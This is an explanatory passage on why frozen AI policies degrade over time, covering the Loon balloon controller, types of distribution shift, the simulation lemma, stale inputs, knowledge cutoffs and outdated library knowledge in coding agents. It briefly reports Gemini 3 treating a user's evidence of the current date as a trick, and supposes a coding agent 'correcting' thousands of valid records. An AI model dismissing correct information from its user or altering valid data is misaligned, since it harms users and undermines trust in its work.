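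The policy has only three actions: go up, go down or stay at the same altitude. According to the Balloon Learning Environment documentation, the balloon descends by pumping in air as ballast, which uses power, and rises by releasing air, which uses almost none. At night it depends on its batteries, so if it uses too much power in the evening, it may be unable to maneuver before dawn. The right action therefore depends on conditions many hours ahead. With a choice every three minutes, there are 3^960 possible sequences of actions in two days.

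Loon and Google trained the policy on tens of millions of hours of simulated flight, Loon's chief technology officer wrote in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020). The simulated winds came from historical weather data. Axios' *A new AI can pilot balloons in the stratosphere* (2020) reported that the researchers added random noise to these winds, a form of domain randomization, so that the policy would experience a range of possible conditions. The reward was highest within 50 kilometers of the station and halved with every 100 kilometers the balloon strayed, according to *How to Drive a Balloon*, a summary of the research.

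The training method estimated the range of possible outcomes for each action, not just the average. Training took more than a month on many computers and produced a neural network with seven hidden layers of 600 units each. In flight, the network made each decision with one quick calculation, and a separate safety layer checked its commands.

The first flight test took place over Peru in July 2019. One balloon used an early version of the learned policy, and another nearby used StationSeeker, a controller that Loon's engineers had refined by hand over many years. The learned policy kept its balloon closer to the target throughout. With only one balloon per controller, this could have been luck, so Loon ran a larger test over the Pacific. A group of balloons flew under a later version, Perciatelli44, for nearly 3,000 hours over 39 days.

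StationSeeker was known to perform very well at this location, but the learned policy kept its balloons in range more often and used less power. *How to Drive a Balloon* reports a 7% improvement in time on target. StationSeeker tended to head straight for the center, overshoot and turn back. The learned policy approached more slowly and often stayed near the edge of the permitted area, which saved energy for later.

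Loon then put the policy into normal operation, including over Kenya, where Loon provided a commercial internet service. This is good evidence that a policy trained in simulation can work in the real world from its first day. The problem was favorable because balloons move slowly, the policy received fresh wind measurements, and Loon had about a decade of flight experience. Loon closed in 2021, so the deployment gives little evidence about how the policy would have performed over many years.

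### Comparing the balloon policy with a planner

Perciatelli44 beat a hand-built controller, but that did not show it was the best possible policy. *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares it with a planner in the public simulator. The planner uses a model of the balloon and the wind to look for the best sequence of actions over the next 12 hours. It carries out the first 72 minutes of the plan, then makes a new one from the balloon's latest position and wind measurements. It needs no training, but its rules are as fixed as the learned policy's.

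Both controllers had the same wind information in 10,000 simulated flights of two days each:

| Result | Planner | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Time within 50 km | 39.4% | 31.8% |
| Average score on the learned policy's own reward | 513 | 426 |
| Average power safety violations | 8.7 | 22.1 |
| Computing time per step | 0.131 seconds | 0.0011 seconds |

The planner kept the balloon in range for an extra 1.8 hours a day. It also scored higher on the reward that the learned policy was trained to maximize, so a badly chosen reward does not explain the difference. Pasetsky and colleagues suggest that the network may be unable to represent a better policy, or that training may not have found one, but they cannot determine which from their experiments.

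The planner's model of the balloon's physics matched the simulator's, an advantage it would lose on a real balloon. This advantage cannot fully explain why the planner did better, because a planner with much simpler physics still beat the learned policy. Frequent replanning mattered more, since the planner did worse than the learned policy when it made a new plan only every 9.6 hours.

The ranking also changed in a separate set of flights in which Pasetsky and colleagues increased the forecast errors. The learned policy outperformed the planner once the errors reached about three times their usual size. The planner treats its wind estimates as exact, so a large error can lead it to follow a bad plan. The learned policy accounts for uncertainty, and its software caps extreme wind speeds before they reach the network. Pasetsky and colleagues suggest that this cap may keep the inputs closer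 to those the network was trained on.

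## How a changing world makes a fixed policy worse

A frozen policy can work well at first and get worse later because the world stops matching the conditions it learned from. Many changes do no harm. Others harm every available policy, so replacing the frozen one would help only a little. Knowing which part of the world has changed helps to tell these cases apart.

### Three ways for data to change

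Suppose a system receives an input x, such as the risk signal on a payment, and the outcome y is whether the payment turns out to be fraud. The joint distribution, P(x, y), gives the probability of each combination. There are two ways to write it as a product:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, name three kinds of change, which can also occur together. The payment-screening agent can illustrate each of them:

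- **Covariate shift** is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. For example, high-signal payments double from 500 to 1,000 of the day's 10,000, and 12% of them are still fraud.
- **Concept drift** is a change in P(y | x). For example, the people behind 45 of the 60 high-signal frauds learn to look low-risk. The fraud rate falls from 12% to 3.3% among high-signal payments (15 of 455) and rises from 0.4% to 0.9% among low-signal ones (85 of 9,545).
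- **A change in the base rate**, also called label shift, is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same. For example, fraud falls from 100 cases a day to 25, and 60% of it still carries a high signal.

A change in the base rate normally changes P(y | x) too, so it is also concept drift under the definition above. It is an unusually simple kind because the odds of fraud change by the same factor for every signal. In the example, the odds fall from 60:440 to 15:440 for high-signal payments and from 40:9,460 to 10:9,460 for low-signal ones, so an engineer who knows the new base rate can correct every estimate by dividing the odds by four.

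### Degradation and regret

Degradation is how far a policy's results have fallen from their earlier level. Regret is the gap between its results and those of the best policy available now, which here means the cheapest one that uses the same two-valued signal. The table shows both for the frozen policy "block high, allow low", which originally cost 6,200 a day.

| Change | Cost of frozen policy | Cost of best rule | Degradation | Regret |
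|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,200 | 6,200 | 0 | 0 |
| High-signal payments double | 8,190 | 8,190 | 1,990 | 0 |
| 45 frauds start to look low-risk | 10,700 | 10,000 | 4,500 | 700 |
| Fraud falls by three-quarters | 3,200 | 2,500 | −3,000 | 700 |

When high-signal payments double, the company's costs rise because there are more frauds and more good payments that look suspicious. Blocking high-signal payments is still right because their fraud rate is well above the break-even rate of 4.8%. No new rule would do better than the existing policy.

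The second change is harmful. The agent still blocks 440 good payments at a cost of 2,200, but it now misses 85 frauds, which cost 8,500. The fraud rate among high-signal payments has fallen below the break-even rate, so the cheapest rule is to allow everything, which costs 10,000 instead of the current 10,700. Switching to that rule would recover only 700 of the 4,500 increase. The other 3,800 comes from the signal becoming less informative, and the company would need a better signal to recover it.

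In the last row, the agent wastes 700 a day by blocking payments that it should now allow. The company may still conclude that the agent is doing well, because the company's costs have halved. A policy's regret can therefore grow while its results improve.

Studies of decline do not always separate deterioration from regret. *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2021) points out that researchers have to test a model in several successive periods to find out whether it deteriorates. Most earlier work instead took models trained in different years and tested them all on one later period. That comparison indicates how much newer data would help, which is close to regret, but it cannot show whether the older model has gotten worse.

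### What can change for an agent

An agent also acts on its surroundings, so more can change than for a system that only predicts outcomes. As before, T gives the probabilities of the next state, O the probabilities of the next observation, and R the expected reward. The warehouse robot learned to brake half a meter from a shelf because it could stop in 0.41 meters. If its wheels wear down and the coefficient of friction falls from 0.5 to 0.4, T changes. The robot now needs 0.51 meters to stop and hits the shelf. If instead its distance sensor starts to read 10 centimeters too long, O changes. The robot then starts braking 0.4 meters away and also hits the shelf.

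If the company decides that robots must stay 30 centimeters from the shelves, R changes. The robot still stops 9 centimeters away, but that now counts as a failure. A change of goals can change which action is right even if the data stay the same. For example, if the cost of blocking a good payment rises from 5 to 20, the break-even fraud rate rises from 4.8% to 16.7%, and the payment agent should stop blocking high-signal payments.

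The robot may also meet a situation that never came up in training, such as a person kneeling in the aisle. This can happen even if T, O and R have not changed.

Behdin and colleagues classify changes by where they come from. They list four sources:

- **The agent's own actions.** A recommendation system that keeps suggesting certain content can change what its users want.
- **The environment's dynamics.** Seasons, aging hardware, market shifts and new regulations change the world for reasons outside the agent's control. Some of these changes repeat, and others are unpredictable.
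- **Goals.** The people responsible for the agent may change their priorities, add a safety constraint or give the agent new capabilities.
- **Novelty.** The agent meets sequences of events that it did not experience in training. The most dangerous are rare events with very bad results, which it may treat as impossible.

Sensors do not have their own category, but Behdin and colleagues mention that a deteriorating sensor can also mislead an agent that is still learning. The cause can also lie inside the agent. According to *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026), agents with frozen weights can get worse as their stored memory deteriorates.

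The list is based on a broad idea of change. Behdin and colleagues describe the environment as a function of everything that has happened so far, and an agent can never return to an earlier history. In this sense, every environment keeps changing, even one in which T, O and R are constant. They argue that novelty is inevitable because the world is far more complex than any agent within it, an idea called the Big World Hypothesis. But a policy can respond well to a new history, as a driver does on an unfamiliar road. The four sources are reasons to expect new conditions, but they do not show that a given policy will fail in them. Behdin and colleagues accept that some policies never need to change, such as the policy of a checkers program whose developers have solved the game.

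### How much a small change can cost

A result called the simulation lemma limits how much a change in the world can alter the value of a fixed policy. According to Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, it originated in research on exploration, where an agent has only an imperfect model of its environment. The same mathematics applies if we compare the world before a change with the world after it. For rewards between 0 and R_max, the form given in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) is equivalent to:

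|V_new(s) − V_old(s)| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ × ε_P × R_max / (2(1 − γ)²)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- V_old(s) and V_new(s) are the total discounted reward to expect from state s before and after the change, if the agent follows the same policy.
- γ is the discount factor.
- R_max is the largest reward the agent can receive in one step.
- ε_R is the largest change in the expected reward for any state and action.
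- ε_P is the largest change in the probabilities of the next state for any state and action. To calculate it, we add up the absolute changes over all possible next states.

The first term covers changes in reward. The agent can lose up to ε_R at every step, and the discounted sum 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ).

The second term covers changes in where the agent ends up. At each step, the change sends it to a different state with probability at most ε_P/2. We divide by two because moving probability from one state to another counts twice in ε_P, once as a fall and once as a rise. From there, the agent can lose at most R_max/(1 − γ), which we multiply by γ because the loss begins one step later. Since this can happen at every step, we multiply by 1/(1 − γ) again.

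If γ = 0.99, R_max = 1, ε_R = 0 and ε_P = 0.01, the agent can earn at most 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The bound is 0.99 × 0.01/(2 × 0.0001) = 49.5, so moving half a percent of the probability at each step might reduce the agent's earnings by almost half of that maximum.

Lobel and Parr show that this is too pessimistic. The standard argument lets the agent go astray again at every step, even if it has already gone astray, and so counts some losses more than once. They prove that the exact worst case, for rewards between 0 and 1, is:

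1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_P/2))

The next table compares the two for γ = 0.99 and ε_R = 0, out of a possible 100.

| ε_P | Standard bound | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.95 | 4.72 |
| 0.01 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.1 | 495 | 83.2 |

The worst case occurs in a world with two states. One gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives 0. Before the change, the agent always stays in the state where it starts. After the change, it moves from the rewarding state to the other with probability ε_P/2 at each step and never returns.

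Typical losses are smaller because most mistakes are not permanent. If the bad state led back to the good one with probability 0.1 at each step, the loss for ε_P = 0.01 would be about 4.3 instead of 33.1. The bound also assumes that every state changes by the maximum amount in the most damaging direction. The textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) includes a version of the lemma that breaks the difference into errors at each step. A change that affects only states the policy never reaches has no effect on the policy's results.

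Lobel and Parr also bound regret. If the frozen policy was optimal before the change, its regret afterwards is at most twice the degradation bound, or 66.2 when ε_P = 0.01. Both bounds assume that the states and actions stay the same after the change and that the policy observes the full state, so they do not cover a faulty sensor or a new kind of situation.

### The Rusting Pendulum

In an appendix, Behdin and colleagues test frozen policies when the dynamics change gradually. Their agent observes the position and speed of a hinged rod and chooses among seven levels of torque, or turning force, to swing the rod upright and keep it there. In the Rusting Pendulum, friction at the hinge grows over time, slowly at first and then faster, with some random variation.

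One agent kept learning for all 250,000 steps of a single run. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers saved a copy of its policy and ran the copy without further learning. They repeated the experiment 30 times and also ran it on an ordinary pendulum, whose friction did not grow.

On the ordinary pendulum, copies frozen later did as well as the agent that kept learning, so freezing a policy did no harm once it had learned enough. The frozen copies got worse on the rusting pendulum because they had not learned to apply the larger torques that a stiffer hinge required. The continual learner stayed close to the best possible performance, so most of the frozen copies' decline was regret, unlike in the payment example.

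The comparison puts frozen policies at a disadvantage. Each copy had experienced only the friction levels up to the moment it was saved, and it had no memory, so it could not estimate the current friction the way OpenAI's robot hand did. A policy with memory and a wider range of training conditions might have declined much less. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that tuning the learning rate might also reduce the gap.

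### Studies of decline over time

Most of the evidence from real data is about prediction models, whose outputs people or other software turn into decisions. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), a widely cited early study, tested four standard types of model on each of 32 datasets covering weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. Each model learned from one year of data and then made predictions for a later date. The study repeated this 20,000 times with random dates and compared each model's later error with its error at the time of training.

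"Temporal quality degradation in AI models" (2022) reports degradation in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, even though the study excluded datasets with abrupt changes and models that predicted poorly to begin with. The 91% figure doesn't measure how much the models worsened, and the patterns varied widely. On one weather dataset, a neural network worked well for about a year and then deteriorated sharply, while a simple linear model remained accurate for several years. Some errors rose and fell with the seasons. A neural network trained on only three months of weather data had larger seasonal errors than one trained on a full year.

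Vela and colleagues' results support the claim that the same drift can ruin one model and leave another almost unaffected. They also conclude that drift alone cannot explain degradation and that its true causes lie in the models, which goes too far. A fixed model's expected error stays the same as long as P(x, y) does, so if its expected error rises, something in the data must have changed.

In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained models on data from earlier years, then tested them on data from later years and, for comparison, on held-back examples from the training years. One result below is an AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

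| Task | Training years | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded gender in yearbook photos | 98.0% | 79.5% |
| Land use in satellite images | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Readmission to hospital | 73.0% | 61.3% |
| Death in hospital (AUC) | 0.909 | 0.729 |
| Topic of a news headline | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| Field of a research paper, from its title | 53.8% | 45.9% |

We can't infer from these figures how common decline is, because Yao and colleagues included only datasets that showed a substantial drop. They left out a rainfall dataset that showed no clear gap between a model trained on earlier months, which was 46.1% accurate, and one whose training data included the later months, which was 47.6% accurate. The decline also wasn't always steady. On the yearbook photos, models did better on pictures from 1991–1996 than on pictures from 1981–1986, although the later ones were further from the training years.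 Yao and colleagues also tried 12 other training methods, including several meant to cope with changing data, and none was consistently better than ordinary training.

More recent work suggests that the training method can affect how quickly a model degrades. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) tested clinical models at a different hospital system from the one where they were trained, and compared their performance with that of models tested on data from the same year as their training data. After two years, a model trained on a single year's data had lost 11.5%, while one trained with the study's own method, which prepares for drift, had lost 2.6%. A third approach lost 1.8% after eight years, but it had the lowest worst-case AUC, 0.731. A slow decline is a poor reason to choose a model, because the model may never have been very good.

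Rahman and Tabassum used records of 1.35 million loans to predict which borrowers would default. A model trained on loans made before 2010 and then left unchanged had an average AUC of 0.608 over the next nine years. Retraining every year on the previous three years of loans raised the average to 0.661. The difference is an estimate of regret, since both approaches were tested on the same borrowers. But some of it may not be due to drift, because the two approaches had different amounts of training data.

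### Cases with little or no decline

*Wild-Time*'s rainfall data are one exception, and a clinical model is another. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review of clinical prediction research, found that predicted risks commonly became less accurate over one to three years, but it also found a model whose predictions remained stable for about three years. Few of the studies it covered had followed a model for more than 12 months, so there is little evidence about what usually happens later.

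Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, examined 25,344 admissions to intensive care units in southern Poland between 2010 and 2020. They divided the admissions into five consecutive periods, fitted a model to the earlier periods and tested it on the next one. The average AUC in the unseen periods was 0.772, almost the same as the 0.769 for a model tested on the data used to fit it.

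The model held up even though the patients had changed considerably. The share with recorded high blood pressure rose from 37.5% to 61.1%, and for 22 of the 48 characteristics examined, the association with death differed between periods. Liberski and colleagues suggest that the model held up because some of these changes offset one another. However, its estimate of overall risk did drift. In the last period, it predicted that 44.4% of patients would die, but 40.5% did.

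An error in the level of predicted risk matters only for some decisions. A hospital that uses such a model to rank patients would get almost the same ranking, but a hospital that acts whenever the predicted risk exceeds a fixed threshold would act too often. The researchers also refitted the model before each test, so the study provides little evidence about how one fixed model would perform over the whole decade.

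A much larger study found a clear decline in performance, though a new model could not easily have prevented it. The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm to identify patients likely to be hospitalized or die within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied a version based on 2016 data, with its coefficients unchanged, to 27.8 million records covering 7.2 million veterans. Among patients in the top tenth for predicted risk, the share who were hospitalized or died fell from 18.3% for scores calculated in 2016 to 14.3% for those calculated in 2020.

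None of the study's measures changed significantly between 2016 and 2018. The decline coincided with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the share of all patients who were hospitalized or died within 90 days fell from about 3.9% to 3.0%. The algorithm's AUC stayed stable, but its estimates for the highest-risk patients became less accurate.

Most of the decline comes from the fall in the base rate. The algorithm always flags a tenth of patients, so when fewer patients become seriously ill, more of those flagged are false alarms. In both 2016 and 2020, the top tenth included about 48% of the patients who were later hospitalized or died. If that share had stayed exactly the same, the fall in the base rate alone would have reduced the 18.3% to about 14.4%. A new algorithm that also flagged a tenth of patients could have avoided the decline only by ranking them better than the original did in 2016.

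## Three kinds of stale data

A frozen agent can make a wrong decision because its information is out of date, even when its policy still suits the world. A delivery robot might brake in response to a camera image from 0.2 seconds ago, follow a map that its owner last updated in March, and recognize vehicles using a policy trained on last year's images. The age of an observation is the time between the sensor reading and the resulting action taking effect. The age of a stored fact is the time since someone last checked it against its source, and the age of the training data is the time since the developer stopped collecting it.

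Information becomes stale when the thing it describes changes, so age alone doesn't make it stale. A ten-year-old map is still right if the streets have not changed, while an image of a highway can be dangerously wrong after one second.

### Replacing the old value

To distinguish stale input from an outdated policy, we can rerun the decision with the current value in place of the old one and everything else unchanged. If the decision is now right, the stale input caused the error; otherwise, the cause is the policy or another input.

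For example, the program that buys toilet paper stocks up when the price is below 90% of its recent average. Suppose the average is $2.00, two dozen rolls remain, and the program orders four dozen because its stored price is $1.70. The current price is $2.10. Given that price, the program would correctly order nothing, so the stored price caused the error. If the current price is $1.70 but the family has moved to an apartment with no room for four dozen rolls, the program still orders too many, and the family needs a different rule.

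The test compares π_θ(· | h) with π_θ(· | h′), where h′ is the history h with the current value inserted. If the agent chooses actions partly at random, we must repeat both runs many times. We also need to know the current value and the right decision, so the test is more useful for investigating a failure than for preventing one.

### The age of an observation

*The Age of Information* (2016) defines the age of the information at a receiver as:

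Δ(t) = t − u(t)

Here t is the present time and u(t) is the time when the sensor took the newest reading that has arrived. The age grows by one second every second and drops when a newer reading arrives. If a sensor takes one reading per second and each arrives 0.2 seconds later, the age climbs from 0.2 to 1.2 seconds between arrivals and averages 0.7 seconds. *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls the highest value, reached just before a new reading arrives, the peak age. An engineer who considered only the 0.2-second transmission delay would greatly underestimate the age of the agent's information.

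Queues can make data much older. Suppose a camera takes 12 images per second, but the software can process only 10 per second and handles them in order. After a minute, it has processed 600 images, and the last of them is 10 seconds old. *The Age of Information* recommends letting a new reading replace any that are still waiting. The software then always works on the latest image, and the age stays below 0.3 seconds. This assumes that the older readings add nothing to the latest one. A policy that estimates speed by comparing successive images may still need some of them.

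For an agent, we also have to add the time it takes to decide and act. Consider a vehicle traveling at 15 meters per second toward a stationary truck. Its distance reading is 0.2 seconds old by the time the brakes respond, so the vehicle has moved 15 × 0.2 = 3 meters since the sensor took the reading. The vehicle needs 22.5 meters to stop, and its policy is to brake when the distance falls to 24 meters. When the brakes respond to a reading of 24 meters, the true distance is 21 meters, so the vehicle hits the truck. With the true distance as input, the same policy would have braked in time.

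The vehicle knows its speed, so it can subtract 3 meters from each reading. This correction is exact only if the speed stayed constant. If the vehicle was already braking at 5 meters per second squared, it covered 2.9 meters in those 0.2 seconds instead of 3. To remove the remaining error, the agent needs to remember its recent actions.

### Decisions based on delayed observations

The same idea works for delayed decisions in general. *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (2022) points out that, with a delay, the agent's visible state and chosen action no longer determine the probabilities of its next observation. For example, a robot can move one meter per step toward a shelf, and its position reports are two steps old. The latest report puts it 5 meters from the shelf. If its last two commands were both "forward", it is now 3 meters away, but if both were "stop", it is still at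 5. The same report can therefore require different actions.

The solution is to add the actions already taken to the agent's state. With a delay of d steps, the agent bases its decision on:

x_t = (s_{t−d}, a_{t−d}, …, a_{t−1})

This augmented state consists of the last state the agent observed and every action it has chosen since. According to *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), older states and actions would add no information about the present. *Delay-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2020) proves a version of this for delayed actions, showing that a policy produces the same pattern of rewards without delay in the augmented problem as it would with the delay in the original one. Developers can therefore use ordinary training methods.

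*Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) notes that this change preserves optimality, meaning that the best policy for the augmented problem is also the best for the delayed one. That policy may still do worse than one that receives observations without delay. For example, a vehicle's record of its own actions can't reveal that a pedestrian stepped into the road 0.1 seconds ago.

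The augmented state also makes the problem larger. If the agent has five possible actions and a delay of four steps, there are 5⁴ = 625 augmented states for every original one. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (2020) explains that if the delay varies at random, the agent has to keep at least the last K actions, where K is the longest possible combined delay in observing and acting. A frozen policy trained for a two-step delay may fail if a slower network raises the delay to four, because its readings are older and it still interprets them as if they were two steps old.

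### When to refresh a stored fact

Maps, price lists and documents record things that can change while the record stays the same. A robot may plan a route over a bridge that closed last week, or a customer-support agent may quote a 30-day refund period after the company has shortened it to 14 days. An agent's own notes can go out of date in the same way.

A developer can refresh the copy on a timer or after an event. Suppose a price changes at random times, on average once every 30 days, and never returns to an earlier value. If the agent checks it every T days, the share of the time that its copy is wrong is:

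1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

Here λ is the average number of changes per day, 1/30.

| Time between checks | Checks per year | Share of time the copy is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 12 | 37% |
| 7 days | 52 | 11% |
| 1 day | 365 | 1.6% |

Most of the daily checks find nothing new. Refreshing on an event means the shop sends a message whenever the price changes. This takes about 12 messages a year, and the copy is wrong only while a message is in transit. But if a message gets lost, the copy stays wrong until the next change, and nothing alerts the agent. A sensible compromise is to rely on messages and also check the price occasionally.

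The right interval also depends on how much harm an old value does. In *Age and Value of Information*, Kosta, Pappas and colleagues (2017) measure the value of an update by how much it reduces the harm from old information, which need not rise in proportion to age. An outdated price may cost the company a few cents on each order, whereas an outdated record of which bridges are closed can ruin a whole delivery. *Age of Changed Information* (2021) describes measures that start counting only when the receiver misses an update, which suits facts that rarely change.

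Coding agents provide an example of both approaches. Version 16.3 of Next.js, a framework for building websites, automatically updates the instruction that directs an agent to the documentation in the user's project, so the agent gets the matching documentation when a developer upgrades the framework. Google offers coding agents a "skill", a package of instructions about its Gemini models, but users have to update it by hand. *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills* (Schmid and McDonald, 2026) warns that old copies could eventually do more harm than good.

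The newest document is not always the right one. A company that still uses an old version of Next.js needs the documentation for that version, even if it is years old.

### Knowledge cutoffs

Language models also store many facts in θ during training. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date when its training data end. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives a cutoff of January 2026, a release date of June 9, 2026, and a promise not to retire the model before June 9, 2027. The model's newest training data were about five months old at release and will be about 17 months old on the earliest retirement date. Developers have to prepare the data, train the model and evaluate it before release, which can take longer than five months. A Google developer put the gap at six to twelve months in a talk summarized in Conffab's *Building SDKs in the Agentic Era*.

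A single cutoff date can mislead because training data come from many sources. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) estimated an "effective cutoff" for each source, the date of the version that most closely matches a model's knowledge. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023, measured how well a model predicted each month's text, and took the month with the best predictions as the effective cutoff.

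RedPajamas, an open model, was trained on a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but it was best at predicting versions from 2019. Cheng and colleagues found two causes. Recent collections of web pages contained many old copies of Wikipedia articles, and the software meant to remove duplicates missed copies with small differences. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in the model's training data were from before 2023.

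Models trained on another dataset, the Pile, closely matched its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia. The Pile's creators deliberately included that copy three times, which gave it more influence than the older versions. These models are now old, and the method measures how well a model predicts a page's wording, not whether it answers questions with the latest information. Still, the study shows that recent data do not automatically replace older data, so a model can describe an event from last month and still give last year's tax rules.

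### Why a model may get today's date wrong

A model's parameters don't track the current date. Unless the harness supplies it, the model has to infer the date from training data that stop at the cutoff and may lean toward earlier years. The researcher Andrej Karpathy encountered this with Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025, a day before its release. According to Storyboard18, the model kept answering that it was 2024 because its initial training data ended that year. When Karpathy offered evidence that it was 2025, the model's replies treated the evidence as a trick.

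Karpathy had forgotten to turn on the search tool. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* reports that with search, the model found the current date and confirmed the headlines Karpathy had given it. The missing search results were only part of the problem, because Karpathy had already supplied the right date in the conversation and the policy gave it too little weight.

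In the Google developer forum post *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*, raoul described a model that treated a 2026 date in a log as a bug. A coding agent that made the same mistake might "correct" thousands of valid records. A reply suggested stating the current date in the prompt, which a harness can easily do automatically.

### Outdated software interfaces

Programmers rely on libraries, which are collections of reusable code. A new version of a library can change its interface, the names and inputs that other code must use. In one test, for example, GPT-4o mini wrote code to draw a chart using an input called "bw", but the requested version of the library needed two inputs with other names. Because a computer can check whether such code works, software provides some of the best measurements of how outdated knowledge affects agents.

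Schmid and McDonald gave Gemini models 117 prompts that required code for Google's own Gemini service. An answer failed if it used one of Google's old libraries. Without help, Gemini 3.0 Pro passed only 6.8% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 28.2% of the time without help and 96.6% with the Gemini API Agent Skill and a tool for downloading current documentation, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap*. This is a large improvement, but the test was narrow because code that used the new library incorrectly could still pass.

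Next.js tested 12 agents in March 2026 on 21 tasks that involved writing or updating code. Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations* reports higher scores for every agent when current documentation came with the project:

| Agent's model | Without documentation | With documentation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 86% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71% | 100% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 52% | 62% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19% | 52% |

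Under the replacement test, missing information caused most of the stronger agents' failures. The weaker agents still failed many tasks when they had the current facts, so their policies also contributed to the failures.

Documentation helps only if the agent reads it. In January 2026, Vercel, the company behind Next.js, compared several ways of providing documentation for features too new to be in the models' training data. *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* reports that the agent passed 53% of the time with no documentation. Adding documentation as an optional skill left the score at 53%, because the agent did not open the skill in 56% of cases. An explicit instruction to use the skill raised the score to 79%. The score reached 100% when the model's input always included an index of the documentation and an instruction to prefer the documentation to what the model had learned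 in training.

Outdated knowledge can also affect what an agent searches for. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) found that 64–87% of agents' text searches within a library were for strings that looked like names in the code, while only 16–20% shared a word with the task. The agents were mostly checking names they remembered. Such a search can show that an old function is gone but may miss a new one with an unfamiliar name.

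Two studies of older models found smaller benefits from documentation. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, tested 11 models on 270 changes to Python libraries made after the models' cutoffs. With a short note about each change, 74.64% of the answers made some use of the update, and 42.55% of those ran successfully. Full documentation raised these figures to 92.87% and 66.36%. The share of all answers that both used the update and ran therefore rose from roughly 32% to 62%.

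Ashik and colleagues attribute many of the remaining failures to old knowledge that overrides the documentation. Their breakdown only partly supports this. After the models had checked their own work, 195 answers still ignored the update, but only 16.4% of these used the old interface alone. Another 781 used the update but failed to run, most often because of incorrect inputs. Some of those inputs may have come from old versions, but others are probably ordinary programming mistakes.

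Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025) asked models to write code for specific library versions released between 2014 and 2023 in *GitChameleon 2.0*. GPT-4.1 solved 48.5% of the problems unaided and 58.5% with a system that searched for relevant documentation. Most of these versions came out before the models' cutoffs, so the models were confusing versions they had probably seen in training. Many failures do not show that a model ignored the right information, because the search system found only about half of the relevant documents.

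More recent agents have less trouble with some kinds of new material. *DoGBench* (2026) tested four agents on writing software documentation. All four scored lower on items dated after their model's cutoff, by 0.3 to 3.7 points out of 100, but differences this small could be due to chance. In December 2026, Nuxt's *AI Agent Evaluations*, which covers another website framework, listed success rates of 97–100% for eight agents, including those using Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. It does not report how much of this depends on access to documentation.

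Facts about the world can be harder to correct if the agent does not look them up. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested eight ways of updating a small model, Qwen3-8B, with facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. The best method, which rewrote the model's instructions rather than changing its parameters, scored 0.24 out of 1 on the changed facts. Over the same updates, the model's score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26.

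## When people, markets and opponents respond to a fixed policy

An agent's decisions can change the data it later meets. If a bank's model rates an applicant as likely to default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when acting on it influences the outcome it predicts. Traffic forecasts are performative because drivers change their routes in response, and stock price forecasts are performative because traders change what they buy. An agent that acts directly also affects its later data. For example, when Lyft's matching system assigns a driver to a ride, it changes where that driver will be next.

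The steering policy discussed earlier also changed the situations it had to handle, but only by moving the car. When people respond to a policy, replacing it can change their behavior again, so the new version's training data may no longer match how they behave.

### A forecast that moves prices

In an invented example, a website forecasts the average price of a crate of apples at a market. Before the website existed, the average was $10. Sellers now look at the forecast and raise their prices, so that:

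average price = 10 + 0.5 × forecast

A model trained on the old prices forecasts $10. Once the website publishes this, the average price becomes $15, so the forecast is $5 too low from the first day. If the developer retrains the model on the new prices, it forecasts $15 and the average rises to $17.50.

| Version | Forecast | Average price that follows | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 15 | 5 |
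| Retrained once | 15 | 17.50 | 2.50 |
| Retrained twice | 17.50 | 18.75 | 1.25 |
| Retrained many times | close to 20 | close to 20 | close to 0 |

A frozen model stays in the top row, so its error remains $5 as long as sellers respond in the same way. If the developer had started with a forecast of $20, freezing it would have done no harm, because $20 is the only forecast that the sellers' response makes correct.

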